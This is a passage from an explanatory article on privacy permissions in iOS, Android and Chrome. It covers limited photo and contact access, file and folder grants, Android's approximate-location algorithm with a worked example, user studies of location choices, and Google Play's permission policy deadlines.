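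Many apps draw their own gallery, either to match the rest of the design or because the developer wrote it before the system pickers improved. If the app has full access, its gallery can look almost the same as an embedded system picker, but the app can read every photo rather than only the ones the user chooses.

In a 2021 talk, Apple's designers said that some people might assume an app had access to their entire library when it only used PHPicker. Apple therefore added a list in iOS 15's Settings of apps that use only the picker. With the embedded picker in iOS 17, it added an explanation on first use and a small privacy badge, because people might worry when an app displayed all their photos without asking.

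The opposite mistake, thinking an app has less access than it does, is more dangerous. An app that already has full access could draw an imitation of the picker, with a badge, and make people think it could see only the photos they tapped. The protection against forged camera gadgets doesn't help here, because the app doesn't need a new grant. Users would have to check Settings to see what access it has.

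Apple's talks offer little evidence on how people use these options. The 2020 talk says that in nearly all cases people do not want to give other companies' apps their whole library, but it cites no survey. Neither that talk nor the 2021 one says how many people choose limited access or understand how it differs from the picker. Apple added explanations in iOS 15 and iOS 17, which suggests that its designers saw a problem but doesn't show how large it was or whether the explanations worked.

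### Requests for more photos, and apps that need them all

An app with access to only a few photos will soon need more, and it can open the selection screen whenever it is running. Apple's documentation for that screen sets no limit on how often an app may do so. Some of these requests are useful, as when someone starts a new journal entry. Others could wear people down until they allow full access, which ends the requests. Roesner and colleagues' criticism of unnecessary prompts applies here too.

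Apple has also added some pressure against granting full access. In iOS 17, the prompt for full access shows the number of photos in the library and a sample of them, so users can see what they would be sharing before they agree. iOS later reminds them periodically that the app still has full access. If an app has only limited access, however, iOS automatically prompts users to keep or change their selection each time the app runs, unless the developer turns this off.

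In its 2020 talk, Apple said that apps for browsing, editing, taking and backing up photos need full access. Backup apps are the clearest case because, with limited access, they would save the selected photos but miss every new one taken with the phone's own camera app, and the owner might discover this only after losing the phone. Backup apps on Android also need the photos' location data to make a faithful copy. Sharkey's change lets them request the original file and returns an error if the system can't provide it, so they don't save an altered version by mistake.

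The case for the other three is weaker. A camera app can work well with limited access, because it automatically gets access to the pictures it saves. If it never displays old photos, Apple's add-only level is enough, and Android has required no permission for saving pictures since version 10. Many editing apps need only one photo at a time, which the picker can supply. But for videos shot in Apple's Cinematic mode, which blurs the background, the picker provides a finished version with the blur fixed in place, so an app that lets people adjust the blur needs library access.

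Google Play's policy restricts the broad photo and video permissions to apps that need them, typically galleries and photo managers, and directs other developers to the picker (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

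## Contacts, files and folders: granting by field and by container

Apps usually need all of a photo, but few need a whole contact card. A card can hold someone's phone numbers, email, home address, birthday and photo, but an app that texts an invitation needs only a phone number. Apple's iOS 18 mostly limits which people an app can look up, while Google's Android 17 also limits which details the app gets about each person.

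### Limited contacts on iPhones

Before iOS 18, an app with permission to read contacts got continuing access to all of them. iOS 18 introduced a two-stage prompt, described in Apple's *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024). The user first chooses in an alert whether to share contacts with the app at all. Tapping Continue opens a second screen, where the user can select contacts or share all of them. Users who select contacts then see their selection on a confirmation screen. The new prompt applies to every app that requests contacts, with no work by the developer. Apps that already had full access kept it, according to Apple's *Accessing the contact store*.

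An app with limited access can read, edit and delete the selected contacts and any it creates. The user can change the selection in Settings. For each selected contact, the app can read every field except notes, which has required special approval from Apple since iOS 13. This is a limit by field, but Apple sets it for each app and the user cannot change it.

Apple also added a button for granting contacts one at a time. When someone types "Maria" into a messaging app's search box, the app lists its own results and places the Contact Access Button below them, where the system fills in a matching contact that the app can't yet read. If only one contact matches, a tap grants access to it. If several match, the tap opens a list to choose from, according to Apple's *ContactAccessButton*. An app that has not yet asked for contacts can also use the button, and the first tap brings up a short prompt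 for limited access.

The button has much the same protections as the access control gadgets that Roesner and colleagues proposed, so an app can't gain access by covering it or faking a tap. Apple also checks that the button is legible. In Apple's example, a button with light grey text on white will not grant access however often the user taps it.

For one-off tasks, such as picking a phone number, iPhones have an older contact picker that needs no permission. It gives the app a one-time copy of the chosen contacts. Limited access is ongoing, so if the user later adds a home address to Maria's card, the messaging app can read that too.

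### Android 17's Contact Picker

On Android 17, the app has to name the types of data it wants before the picker opens. Google's *ContactsPickerSessionContract* allows eleven types, including names, phone numbers, postal addresses, employers and relatives. The picker shows only contacts that have at least one of the requested types, and the app receives only those types of data. A mandatory notice lists the requested fields for the user, according to Google's *Android Contact Picker*. The user can choose only one contact unless the developer allows more, in which case the default limit is 50. Developers can lower that limit or raise it to at most 100.

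When the user confirms the selection, the picker writes the chosen details into a separate store, marks them as belonging to that app, and returns a session URI, a temporary address from which the app can read them. The app never queries the address book itself. Only the system picker can create these sessions. A periodic cleanup job deletes session data more than 24 hours old.

The time limit applies to the address, not to what the app does with the data. Walker (2026), in *Contact Picker*, presents temporary access as a way to stop access lasting longer than necessary, but also advises developers to save the selected data immediately. An app that does so can keep the phone numbers indefinitely, though it won't receive later changes to those contacts once its access ends.

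### An example with 400 contacts

Suppose someone has 400 contacts, each with a name, mobile number, email address, home address, birthday and employer. An app needs to text an invitation to two of them.

| | Full access on an iPhone | Limited access on an iPhone | Android 17 picker, phone number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Details the app can read | 2,400 | 12 | 4 |
| Operations | Read, edit, create and delete | The same, for the two contacts and any the app creates | Read |
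| Contact the user adds next week | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Birthday the user corrects next week on a chosen card | Included | Included | Not included |

The last column has four details instead of two because the sample code in Google's *Contact picker* reads each person's display name along with the number.

Selecting two people removes 2,388 of the 2,400 details, and limiting the fields removes only eight more. But those eight include the home addresses and birthdays of the two people invited, which selecting contacts alone would still share. The developer still decides which fields to request, so an app that asks for home addresses will get them for the chosen contacts if the user sees the notice and continues.

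### The objection from social apps

Many social apps grew by reading address books and showing new users which of their friends had already joined. Roose (2024) reported in *Did Apple just kill social apps?* that some developers feared iOS 18 would end this. Nikita Bier, who has created and sold several viral apps, said that new apps for friends could be "dead on arrival".

Selective sharing could hurt a new app more than an established one. Suppose four of a user's 400 contacts have joined a new app. If the user shares the whole address book, the app finds all four. If the user shares ten contacts at random, there is about a 90% chance that it finds nobody. An established app that half the contacts use would find about five of the same ten. People don't choose at random, and close friends may be more likely to join the same apps. But the user can't tell who has joined a new app, so they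 can't know which contacts to share.

Established apps have other advantages too. They keep the full access they already had, and their existing users have already found their friends. Developers also complained to Roose that Apple's own iMessage doesn't have to ask for access to contacts.

Apple replied that people shouldn't face an all-or-nothing choice when their contacts may include a therapist or a former partner. It also told Roose that sharing might rise, because people who would have refused could now share a few contacts. Bier disagreed, saying that data from startups he advised showed a significant drop in sharing, and that the number of people sharing ten or fewer contacts had risen by as much as 25% in some apps. The second figure is consistent with both accounts, since it would rise if people who once shared everything cut back or if people who once refused began to share a little.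 Other developers reported similar declines but would not be named.

The harm to new apps is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. It is a weak argument for restoring the old prompt, since anyone who wants help finding friends can still share the whole address book. Google Play's new contacts rule also allows for apps that need ongoing access to all contacts, and the software vendor Capawesome thinks a messaging app could justify that access to help users find friends.

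Encryption might reduce the conflict. Apple has designed a caller identification service in which the phone sends an encrypted number and a server looks for a match without learning the number. A similar lookup might let a new app find a user's friends without collecting address books, though Apple built this one only for incoming calls.

### The people in the address book

Both sides in this dispute focus on the phone's owner, but the people listed in the contacts are never asked, even though the phone numbers and birthdays are theirs. Someone who refuses to give an app their own address book can still appear in the app's database because a friend shared theirs.

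Limited access reduces this exposure without removing it. Suppose ten of Maria's acquaintances use an app, and each has 400 contacts, including her. Under full access, the app gets her details as soon as one of the ten agrees. If each instead shares ten contacts at random, the chance that at least one person shares her details is about 22%. Her close friends are more likely to select her than chance would suggest, so the real figure could be higher.

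App store rules offer the contacts some protection. In June 2018, Apple banned developers from building databases out of users' contacts for their own purposes and from selling the data, according to Fortune's *Apple Bars Apps From Scraping Address Books and Spamming Contacts* (2018). No technical barrier enforces the ban, so it depends on Apple catching developers who break it. Some apps have shut out users who refused to share contacts, according to BusinessGhana's *iOS 18 cracks down on apps asking for full address book access*. A user can now try to satisfy such an app by sharing one harmless contact, but the app can detect limited access and require more.

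### Files on Android

Android 10 introduced scoped storage, which ended apps' direct access to shared folders and became mandatory for apps built for Android 11 or later. An app needs permission to read photos, videos or music from other apps, and the user's consent to change them. According to Google's *Scoped storage*, one aim was to protect sensitive documents that people save in folders such as Download.

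To enforce these rules, Android 11 passes operations on shared files through a system component that can allow them, refuse them or remove part of the data. In Google's tests on a Pixel 2 phone, this checking could make random reads and writes take up to twice as long.

An app that needs a document from elsewhere, such as a PDF, opens the system's file picker. The app then receives a URI with read and write access to the chosen file, according to Google's *Access documents and other files from shared storage*. No permission prompt appears. The grant lasts until the phone restarts, unless the app saves it.

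Since Android 5.0, apps have also been able to ask for access to a folder and all the files and subfolders inside it. Since Android 11, they can no longer request the top level of the phone's storage or the Download folder itself. People can still choose a folder they created within Download, according to CommonsWare's *SAF Restrictions*.

Android also gives developers a reason to ask for folders, because it limits how many file grants an app can save. CommonsWare's *Count Your SAF Uri Permission Grants* (2020) warned that a user could exceed a limit of 128 in a single selection, and advised developers who need many documents from one place to request the folder instead. This works against least privilege, because an app can end up with a whole folder even when the user was willing to pick the files one by one.

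### Files on Macs and iPhones

A Mac app in Apple's App Sandbox starts with access to little more than its own files. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that the system displays the Open dialog in a separate process, then extends the app's access to whatever the user selects. Apple calls this Powerbox, as the researchers do. The developer declares in advance whether the app needs to only read selected files or also write to them. Selecting a folder grants access to everything inside it, including nested folders.

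To keep access to a file after quitting, a Mac app creates a security-scoped bookmark, a saved reference that carries permission to use the file. The next time it runs, the app turns the bookmark back into a file address and tells the system when it starts and finishes using the file. The developer can make the bookmark read-only, which suits an app that edits a file once and later only displays it. On iPhones, apps save access to a chosen folder with an ordinary bookmark, as Apple's engineers confirm in the forum thread *iOS folder bookmarks*.

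A person who opens one document may also be granting access to others. A programming project, for instance, may refer to source code and images stored elsewhere. Apple lets an app save bookmarks to those files inside the project file, and any app with access to the project can then use the bookmarks to reach them.

### Files in the browser

Websites can ask for files and folders through the File System Access API, which Chrome and Edge support but Firefox and Safari do not. According to Google's *The File System Access API* (2024), a site can read an existing file once the user chooses it, but the browser asks again before the site can change it. Saving a new file requires no extra prompt, because the user has just chosen its name and location.

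Google originally meant these grants to be short-lived. *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, dominickn's design document for Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), said that websites should lose access when the user closes them and that only installed web apps should keep it. dominickn also wanted to avoid double prompts, in which the browser asks for permission and then shows a file picker.

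The short grants led to repeated prompts. People who used the web version of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, had to approve the same folder each time they returned. Google's *Persistent permissions for the File System Access API* describes how Chrome 122 addresses this by offering "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" and "Don't allow". Sites can therefore keep access even if the user hasn't installed them, contrary to the earlier principle. "Allow on every visit" also applies to files and folders that the user opens on the site later, so someone who chooses it to avoid repeated prompts about one folder makes future grants to that site permanent too.

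### Lists of items and containers

Selecting 40 files creates a list grant, which covers those 40 files until the grant ends. Selecting a folder creates a container grant, which covers whatever the folder holds when the app reads it. Adding a file to the folder therefore widens the grant without a permission screen, whether the file is added by the user, another app, or a file-syncing service.

Consider a folder of 40 appliance manuals that someone shares with a note-taking app. The next day, they save a tax return in the same folder. If they had selected the 40 manuals individually, the app couldn't open the return. With a folder grant, the result varies a little between systems:

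- On Android, the app can read the return and also change it, because the folder grant normally includes writing.
- On a Mac, the app can read it if it is still running or has saved a bookmark to the folder. Whether it can write depends on what the developer declared and on the bookmark.
- In Chrome, a site that is open can read it immediately, and a site with permission for every visit can read it the next time the user returns. Writing requires permission to edit the folder.

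None of these systems prompts the user about the new file. WICG's *File System Access*, the draft specification for the browser interface, has a file inside a shared folder inherit the folder's permission, so the browser has no separate decision to present. It also warns that people may not realise how many files a folder contains even when they first share it.

A website may not have to search for the new file either. Chrome's developers built a feature that notifies a site when something changes in a folder, including when a file has "appeared" (Google, *The File System Observer API origin trial*). The feature covers only files and folders the user has already shared (Lee, 2024, *Intent to Ship*), so a site can't use it to watch the rest of the computer. This limit doesn't protect the tax return, because the user has shared the folder it is in.

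A list grant fixes which files an app can open, but not what those files contain. A spreadsheet that is empty when the user shares it may hold salaries a month later. Similarly, under iOS 18's limited contacts access, an app can read details that the user later adds to a shared contact card. A snapshot avoids this by fixing the contents too, but an app that has to save changes to the original file can't work from a snapshot alone.

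### When to share a folder

A list grant suits tasks in which the user can name the items, such as attaching a contract to an email or editing one document. It is also better when a folder mixes harmless and private files, as the Download folder usually does. It becomes inconvenient when the collection grows. If the note-taking app has access to 40 individually selected manuals and the user buys a dishwasher, they must select its manual themselves.

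A container grant suits work on a collection that changes, such as a programming project or a music library. A code editor has to find files that the user can't list in advance, and it creates new ones as it runs. The safest arrangement is a dedicated folder with nothing else in it. The user then has to remember which apps can see the folder each time they save something there, which may be months after they granted access. Read-only access also helps because it prevents the app from damaging a tax return saved there, though the app could still leak it.

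A time limit on the contents would address the tax return problem directly. Apple already lets iPhone users who give a budgeting app continuing access to their financial data choose the date of the earliest transactions to include. A folder grant would instead need a latest date, so that it covered files already present and the user was asked about later ones. That would suit a folder of manuals but cause constant prompts in a programming project.

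### How revocation works

Who can end a grant depends on the system. On an iPhone, the user can go to Settings and remove people from the contacts an app can see. Chrome lists the files and folders a site can use, and the user can withdraw access to them individually or all at once from the address bar. Chrome also withdraws access automatically when a tab has been in the background for a while. Android and Mac apps can give up saved or active file access themselves. Mac developers have a practical reason to do this, because an app that holds access to too many files at once may be unable to access new ones until it restarts.

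Revoking access to a container is less precise than revoking access to an item on a list. Under the WICG draft, a file follows its folder's permission, so the user can't withdraw access to the tax return and leave access to the manuals in place without moving the return out of the folder. Revoking access to the whole folder may not be enough if the user also opened the return separately, because the draft allows a file to have its own permission in addition to the one from its folder. Moving the return ends the access that came through the folder, but if the app has already copied the file, neither step removes the copy.

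## Approximate location: less detail instead of fewer items

A phone has only one current position, so the system can narrow an app's access to it only by making it less exact. Apple's *What's new in location*, a 2020 talk for developers, describes a dating app that needs only a person's town and a local events app that doesn't need their hotel. iOS and Android present the choice between exact and approximate location differently, and they use different methods to blur the position.

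### The corner toggle and the side-by-side choice

On an iPhone, the location prompt includes a small map with the label "Precise: On" in the corner. Tapping the label turns precise location off and replaces the blue dot on the map with a large circle, so the user can see what the app would get. Android's prompt shows "Precise" and "Approximate" side by side, above the buttons that set how long access lasts. Both systems select precise location by default, so anyone who allows access without changing the setting shares their exact position. iPhone users also have to notice the label to learn that they can share an approximate location instead. In Android 17, Google redesigned the prompt to make the two options look more distinct, according to Android Developers.

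Android Developers' *Approximate location* explains that before Android 12, the level of detail depended on which of two permissions the developer had requested. Apple's version has applied to every app since iOS 14. Developers can't opt out, but they can ask for less detail. A setting in the app makes approximate location the default and removes the label from the prompt, so that nobody shares more by accident. Apple's TV app uses this setting because it needs only a rough position to apply regional broadcasting rules.

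An iPhone app with approximate location can also request temporary access to the precise location for a feature such as navigation. The app must display a reason, and the access ends when the user closes it. Android 17's location button serves a similar purpose. Chrome on Android now also lets users choose between precise and approximate location for each website, according to PPC Land's *Chrome on Android now lets users share approximate location with websites*.

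### Why random error is not enough

Adding a new random error to each reading doesn't hide a position from an app that can ask repeatedly, because the errors average out. *WiFi location scrambling could hide the location better*, a bug report about Linux location software, describes an extreme case. The software shifted only the latitude, by one of six amounts. An attacker could collect readings until two were 6 km apart, then take the midpoint as the true position.

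Apple therefore rounds the position instead. The iPhone places the user in one of a set of regions and gives the app the region's centre and radius. The user could be anywhere inside that circle. The radius is typically about 5 km, but it can be a couple of kilometres in a dense city and 10 km or more in the countryside. Near a border, Apple tries to keep the centre in the right country. In Apple's example, drivers in El Paso get regions centred in Texas, and a driver in Juárez gets regions centred in Mexico. The phone recalculates the region only about four times an hour.

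Apple hasn't explained the method in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. Google's documentation is vaguer still, but Android's source code is public.

### Android's algorithm

The method dates from 2012, when Pelly, in *Improve coarse locations*, combined a random offset with rounding to a grid. The grid spacing was then 200 m. Lease, in *Secure setting for LocationFudger's accuracy*, later raised the default to 2,000 m. The system calculates an approximate location as follows:

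1. It removes the phone's speed, direction and altitude from the reading, since these could give away detail.
2. It moves the position by a hidden random offset, with one part running north–south and the other east–west. Each part comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 500 m, a quarter of the grid spacing.
3. It rounds the latitude to the nearest grid line.
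4. It uses the rounded latitude to calculate the spacing of the grid in degrees of longitude, then rounds the longitude.
5. It gives the app the resulting grid point, with a stated accuracy of 2,000 m, or worse if the original reading was worse.

Pelly's code also limits apps with approximate location to one update every ten minutes. Android Developers' *Request location permissions* describes approximate location as accurate to within about 3 square kilometres, although each square of a 2,000 m grid covers 4 square kilometres.

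Rounding provides most of the protection. Someone who stays at home produces the same grid point all day, so an app gains nothing by averaging the readings. But when the reading jumps from one grid point to the next, an app can infer that the user has just crossed the line halfway between them, which gives one of the two coordinates almost exactly. The offset prevents this by moving the lines an unknown distance.

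Pelly had to decide how often the offset should change. If the phone drew a new one for each reading, someone living near a boundary would produce a mixture of two grid points, and the proportions would show how far away the boundary was. If the offset never changed, an app that worked it out once could correct for it permanently. Pelly's code instead updates each part of the offset slightly, at most once an hour:

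new offset = 0.99955 × old offset + 0.03 × fresh random offset

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the offset keeps the same typical size as it drifts. With a standard deviation of 500 m, each part of the offset typically changes by about 15 m in an hour and 73 m in a day.

An app could still discover the offset through the fake positions that developers can feed a phone for testing. The system used the same offset for fake and real positions, so anyone who supplied known positions and watched the results could work it out. Nagarkar's *Prevent mock location from leaking fudger offsets* fixed this by giving each source of location data its own offset and resetting it when a fake source is removed.

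### A worked example

Suppose a phone is in Münster, Germany, at 51.9600° north and 7.6200° east, and its current offset is 300 m north and 400 m west. Android uses 111,000 m per degree of latitude, so grid lines 2,000 m apart are 2,000 ÷ 111,000 = 0.018018° of latitude apart. A degree of longitude gets shorter farther from the equator, so Android divides 0.018018° by the cosine of the latitude to get the longitude spacing.

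| Step | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 51.9600° | 7.6200° |
| After the offset | 51.9627° | 7.6142° |
| Grid spacing | 0.018018° | 0.029243° |
| Position divided by spacing | 2,883.93 | 260.38 |
| Nearest whole number | 2,884 | 260 |
| Position the app receives | 51.9640° | 7.6031° |

The app receives a point about 1.2 km from the phone. Without the offset, the longitude would have been 260.58 grid steps and rounded up to 261, so the app would have received the next grid point to the east. The offset matters most near the boundary between two grid points, and the phone is only about 160 m from this one.

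The system rounds the latitude first because an app could otherwise work out the unrounded latitude from the longitude, as it could with the code that Pelly replaced. In the same example, if the system had calculated the longitude spacing from the unrounded latitude, 51.9627°, it would have returned a longitude of 7.60286° instead of 7.60307°. An app that knew the method could then divide 260 × 0.018018 by 7.60286 to get 0.61617, the cosine of 51.9627°. Only the 300 m offset would still protect the true latitude.

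### Larger cells where fewer people live

A 2 km square can contain a whole city district or a few farms. Google acknowledged in its Android 17 announcement that such a square might hold only "a handful of users" in thinly populated areas. Google therefore added a version that uses larger cells where fewer people live.

The new version still applies the hidden offset. According to Barman's *Coarse locations based on population density*, the system then looks up how large a cell to use and gives the app the cell's centre. The cells come from S2, which divides the Earth's surface into progressively smaller pieces. A later change in the copy of Android's code hosted by e Foundation, the developer of the Android-based /e/OS, lists the cells' approximate widths. The table applies some of these widths to two illustrative places, a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre and open country with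 five.

| Cell | Area | People in the city | People in open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grid, 2 km wide | 4 km² | 40,000 | 20 |
| Smallest new cell, 1.13 km wide | 1.3 km² | 13,000 | 6 |
| 2.25 km wide | 5.1 km² | 51,000 | 25 |
| 5.05 km wide | 25.5 km² | 255,000 | 128 |
| 9 km wide | 81 km² | 810,000 | 405 |

Under the old grid, the city user shares a cell with 2,000 times as many people as the country user. Moving the country user to a 9 km cell increases the number of people there from 20 to 405, still far below the city's 40,000. The cell would have to be about 89 km wide to match the city, which is too large for a useful list of nearby shops.

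The smallest new cell is also smaller than the old grid square. If Android uses it in dense cities, apps there will get a more precise position than before, though thousands of people will still share that position. Google's announcement doesn't specify the cell size for each population density.

The density information comes from a separate component, such as Google Play Services, and doesn't arrive immediately. The phone therefore stores up to 20 recent cells and uses a default size everywhere else. The first reading in a new area may use this default, whatever the local population.

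Sources disagree about when the feature arrived. Android Authority's *Android 16 fixes a big privacy flaw in its 'approximate' location setting* (2025) assigns it to Android 16. The code was switched on in Pixel phones, but the article couldn't confirm that the phones were using it. In March 2026, the Android Developers Blog presented it as an improvement in Android 17. The most likely explanation is that Google shipped the code in Android 16 and announced it as a feature of the next version. Barman's code falls back to the old grid if the feature is off or no density information is available, so two phones running Android 16 could behave differently.

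### What people choose

In *Approximate vs Precise*, Google researchers Berke and Johnson (2026) tested whether people choose a sensible level of detail when a prompt offers both approximate and precise location. They showed 2,579 Android users in the United States a prompt for each of three imaginary apps: a wallpaper app, which doesn't need location; a local news app, which needs only the general area; and a ride-sharing app, which works best with the exact pick-up point.

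| Choice | Wallpaper | Local news | Ride-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 19.1% | 23.9% | 88.5% |
| Approximate | 38.0% | 59.2% | 9.1% |
| Don't allow | 42.9% | 16.9% | 2.4% |

Of those who allowed access, 90.7% chose precise location for ride-sharing and 71.3% chose approximate location for local news, so most matched the level of detail to the task. People were worse at recognising when an app needed no location. Only 42.9% refused the wallpaper app, and almost one in five gave it their precise location.

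The researchers also varied the reason in the prompt. Some participants saw no reason, while others saw an informative one, a vague one, or one that mentioned advertising. These variations had no measurable effect. The wallpaper app's refusal rate was 40.9% with no reason and 42.1% when the app said it would use location for advertising. Afterwards, only 32% of participants could identify the reason they had just seen for the ride-sharing app. These results cast doubt on how well the explanations Apple requires for temporary precise access protect users.

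People aged 55 or over had about 28% higher odds of allowing location access than people aged 18 to 34. Among those who allowed it, the older group also had about 29% higher odds of choosing precise location.

These choices were hypothetical, and the prompts had no option preselected. Real prompts preselect precise location, and people tend to keep defaults, so the real share choosing it is probably higher. The experiment also used only Android's layout, so it can't show whether iPhone users do worse with the corner toggle.

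People may also misjudge what "approximate" means. In a 2014 survey of 106 people by Fu and Lindqvist, participants expected approximate location to cover a much larger area than it did. Neither system offered the choice for individual apps until years later, but people can still make this mistake when a prompt shows only the word "Approximate" without a distance.

### When apps get only an approximate position

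Approximate location is of little use if the app then stops working. The study of 72 apps, *Approximate vs. precise location in popular location-based services*, tested in 2022 whether apps still work with it. One researcher used 36 popular apps on an iPhone and the same 36 on an Android phone, in two German cities and a forest, first with precise and then with approximate location.

With approximate location, 44.9% of the apps' location functions didn't work or worked only in a limited way. Android apps accounted for about three quarters of these failures. Sharing a location with someone else failed most often, in 70% of cases. Information about the surroundings, such as the weather, failed least often but was unavailable in 30.7% of cases. The researcher also tried typical tasks from start to finish and could complete only 29.7% of them. With easier goals, such as finding a nearby restaurant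 instead of the nearest one, the researcher could complete 38.1%.

Some failures were unavoidable, since an app can't trace a running route from points 2 km apart. But wetter.com's Android weather app was still trying to add the current location after more than a minute, and what3words showed a map of Bristol to a user in Essen. Neither app needed an exact position to do better. *Anatomization and Protection of Mobile Apps’ Location Privacy Threats* (Fawaz, Feng and Shin, 2015) had already judged that 48% of the Android apps requesting precise location could manage with roughly postcode-level positions. Many of the later failures therefore probably happened because developers had never planned for approximate location. Android's version was less than a year old at the time of the tests, so apps may have improved since.

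Some apps also led users to give up the narrower grant. In 41.7% of the Android apps, a prompt asked users to turn on location services, which were already on. Agreeing gave the app their precise location, and the prompt didn't mention this. None of the iPhone apps did this. Users who had chosen approximate location could lose that protection while trying to fix an apparent fault, and would find out only by checking Settings.

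Even an app built around exact positions can work with approximate ones, as Apple Maps does. Apple's *Design for location privacy* describes how the designers replaced the blue dot with a shaded circle and removed arrival times that the app could no longer calculate. Maps requests the precise position only when someone asks for directions from their current location, and they can type a starting point instead. In the tests, by contrast, 22% of apps showed the approximate position as an exact point on the map, which could mislead someone who was lost.

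### What repeated readings reveal

Approximate location limits the detail of each reading, but an app opened several times a day still gets many readings. To study how much apps can infer from occasional access, Fawaz and colleagues combined data on how 425 apps read location with records of where more than 100 people used them. Most apps read location only while open, and in one of the groups, 98% of sessions began and ended in the same place, so a single reading per session was enough to record a visit.

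The team compared each app's record of visits with the person's real routine, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ H(i) × log(H(i) ÷ p(i))

Here H(i) is the share of the app's readings taken at place i, and p(i) is the share of time the person spends there. A result of zero means the app's readings match the person's routine exactly. Suppose someone spends 60% of their time at home, 30% at work and 10% at a gym. If an app records them five times at home, four times at work and once at the gym, the result is about 0.03 bits.

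The score was below 1 bit for 40% of app-user pairs. This is a loose standard, because an app that had seen the person in the example only at home would score about 0.7, even though a home address is often enough to identify someone.

Fawaz and colleagues also concluded that 70% of the apps posed a profiling threat to at least one user. That figure is probably too high. Their test counted an app as a threat unless its record differed significantly from the person's routine, and a record with only a few readings rarely does.

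The study defined places as circles with a radius of 50 m, so its results apply to precise location. Approximate location would merge a home with the corner shop but not with an office across town, so the combination of home and work areas can still single people out. If the 40,000 residents of one city cell work in equal numbers in 100 other cells, about 400 of them will share each pair of home and work cells. If each also has a third regular destination, spread just as evenly, only about four people will share all three. Real commutes are less even, so people with unusual combinations are easier to identify than in this example, and people with common ones are harder to identify.

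When an iPhone app asks the system to report visits, approximate location blurs the place but not the time. In Apple's example, an app with precise location receives the coordinates of an office in Apple Park and an arrival time of 10:08, while an app with approximate location receives a point somewhere in Cupertino and the same arrival time. Over several weeks, such reports can show someone's working hours and when their home is likely to be empty.

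Apple blocks one way of recovering an exact position. Apps can normally ask for an alert when the phone enters or leaves a chosen area, but these alerts don't work with approximate location. Otherwise, an app could draw a small circle around a suspected home address and wait for the user to arrive.

### Routes around the setting

The setting controls only what an app gets from the phone's location service. Apps can also estimate a position from the phone's IP address. TechNadu's *iOS 14 Will Add “Approximate Location” in the App Permission Options* points out that a weather app could find the user's city this way. *Adding random offsets to precise location doesn't reduce accuracy given repeated observations*, another bug report about Linux location software, notes that this method can give wildly incorrect results. But it needs no location permission, so an app may be able to tell roughly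 which city a user is in even if they refused access.

Nearby Wi-Fi networks can reveal much more. Apple's *Location Services & Privacy* says that iPhones report the positions of Wi-Fi hotspots and mobile phone masts to a shared database, which helps other devices work out where they are. Fawaz and colleagues note that an app able to read the list of nearby hotspots could send it to another company's similar service. If that worked, choosing approximate location would make no difference. The team did not include such methods in its measurements, so they understate the risk in this respect.

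Advertising and analytics libraries, ready-made code that developers include in their apps, give companies another way to obtain a precise location. Google's advertising library was in 499 of the 1,165 location-aware apps that Fawaz and colleagues examined. Suppose someone gives a taxi app their precise position and a news app only an approximate one. If both apps contain the same library and pass it their location, its operator can match the two records through a device identifier and obtain the precise position. The user chose correctly for each app, but neither permission prompt showed which companies' code the app contained.

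People also disclose their location by typing a delivery address or sharing a photo that contains coordinates. Some services have separate settings for how they use this kind of information. *Understanding Users’ Perspectives on Location Privacy Management on iPhones* (Ma, Sew and colleagues, 2024) found that Twitter by default personalised content according to places the user had been, whatever the iPhone's location setting. Users had to go through five levels of screens in the app to turn this off.

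## When an app may still ask for everything

A picker protects people only in the apps that use it, and many developers would rather keep the broad permission, which lets them design their own gallery or friend list and gives them data they might want later. iPhone users can now respond to a request for all their photos or contacts by sharing only the ones they choose. Android's contacts permission still covers the whole address book, so the privacy of contacts there depends heavily on which apps may request it.

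The older Android contact picker also gave developers a technical reason to keep the permission. *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026) explains that before Android 17, an app that let the user pick a person received little more than an identifier and a display name. Phone numbers and email addresses were in a separate table, which the app couldn't read without permission for all contacts. An app could avoid this by asking the user to pick a phone number instead of a person, but one that only replaced its custom contact list with the system's would still have needed the permission.

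App stores can change developers' incentives because they decide which apps to distribute. Google had already used this power to restrict access to text messages and call logs. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps from the Play Store* reports that Google announced it would remove apps requesting either permission unless their developers had submitted a form declaring the need for it.

### Google Play's test

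Google Play now uses the same method for photos, and will soon use it for contacts and precise location. An app may request the broad permission only if a narrower option isn't enough for its core functionality. Google defines core functionality as the app's main purpose, which the developer must describe in the store listing and without which the app wouldn't work.

| | Photos and videos | Contacts | Precise location |
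|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2023 | 15 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Fully binding | 28 May 2025 | 27 January 2027 | 27 January 2027 |
| Apps covered | Built for Android 13 or later | Built for Android 17 or later | Built for Android 17 or later, for the location button |
| Narrower option | A system picker | The Android Contact Picker | The location button or approximate location |

Google introduced the photo rule in stages. In September 2024 it began asking developers to remove the photo and video permissions or submit a declaration. From 22 January 2025 it blocked updates to apps that had not complied, unless the developer had requested an extension. Since 28 May 2025, apps that break the rule have risked removal from the store. Google's policy pages don't include a count of the apps it has removed, so the rule's effect is hard to judge.

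Google's written test for full photo access has become stricter. Google originally asked whether an app used photos often. Uploading a profile picture or a photo of a cheque counted as infrequent, while social apps, messaging apps and photo editors could argue that they needed photos regularly. Google now asks whether a system picker would be enough. A social app whose users post every day passes the old test but may fail the new one, because those users could choose each photo in a picker. However, Google (2026) described its April changes to the photo policy as a clarification and said that enforcement would stay the same, so social apps that passed the old test may never have to switch to a picker.

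Google first set 28 October 2026 as the deadline for contacts and location. Google's *Policy Deadlines* now gives 27 January 2027 for both, as does Guyot (2026), in *Android 17*. Developers can extend that by 30 days, to 26 February. Google therefore can't yet have removed any app under either rule. For now, developers get warnings from automatic checks. Manuel (2026), in *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies*, announced that from 27 October these checks would point out likely problems before a developer submitted an app for review.

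Even after that, the contacts rule will cover only apps built for Android 17 or later. Developers choose which version to build for, above a minimum that Google raises every year, so those who want to keep the permission can delay building for Android 17. According to Google's *Policy updates*, new apps and updates had to be built for Android 15 or later from 31 August 2025. If the minimum rises by one version each August, developers won't have to build for Android 17 until August 2027, and an app that gets no updates could stay outside the rule for longer.

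### The declaration form

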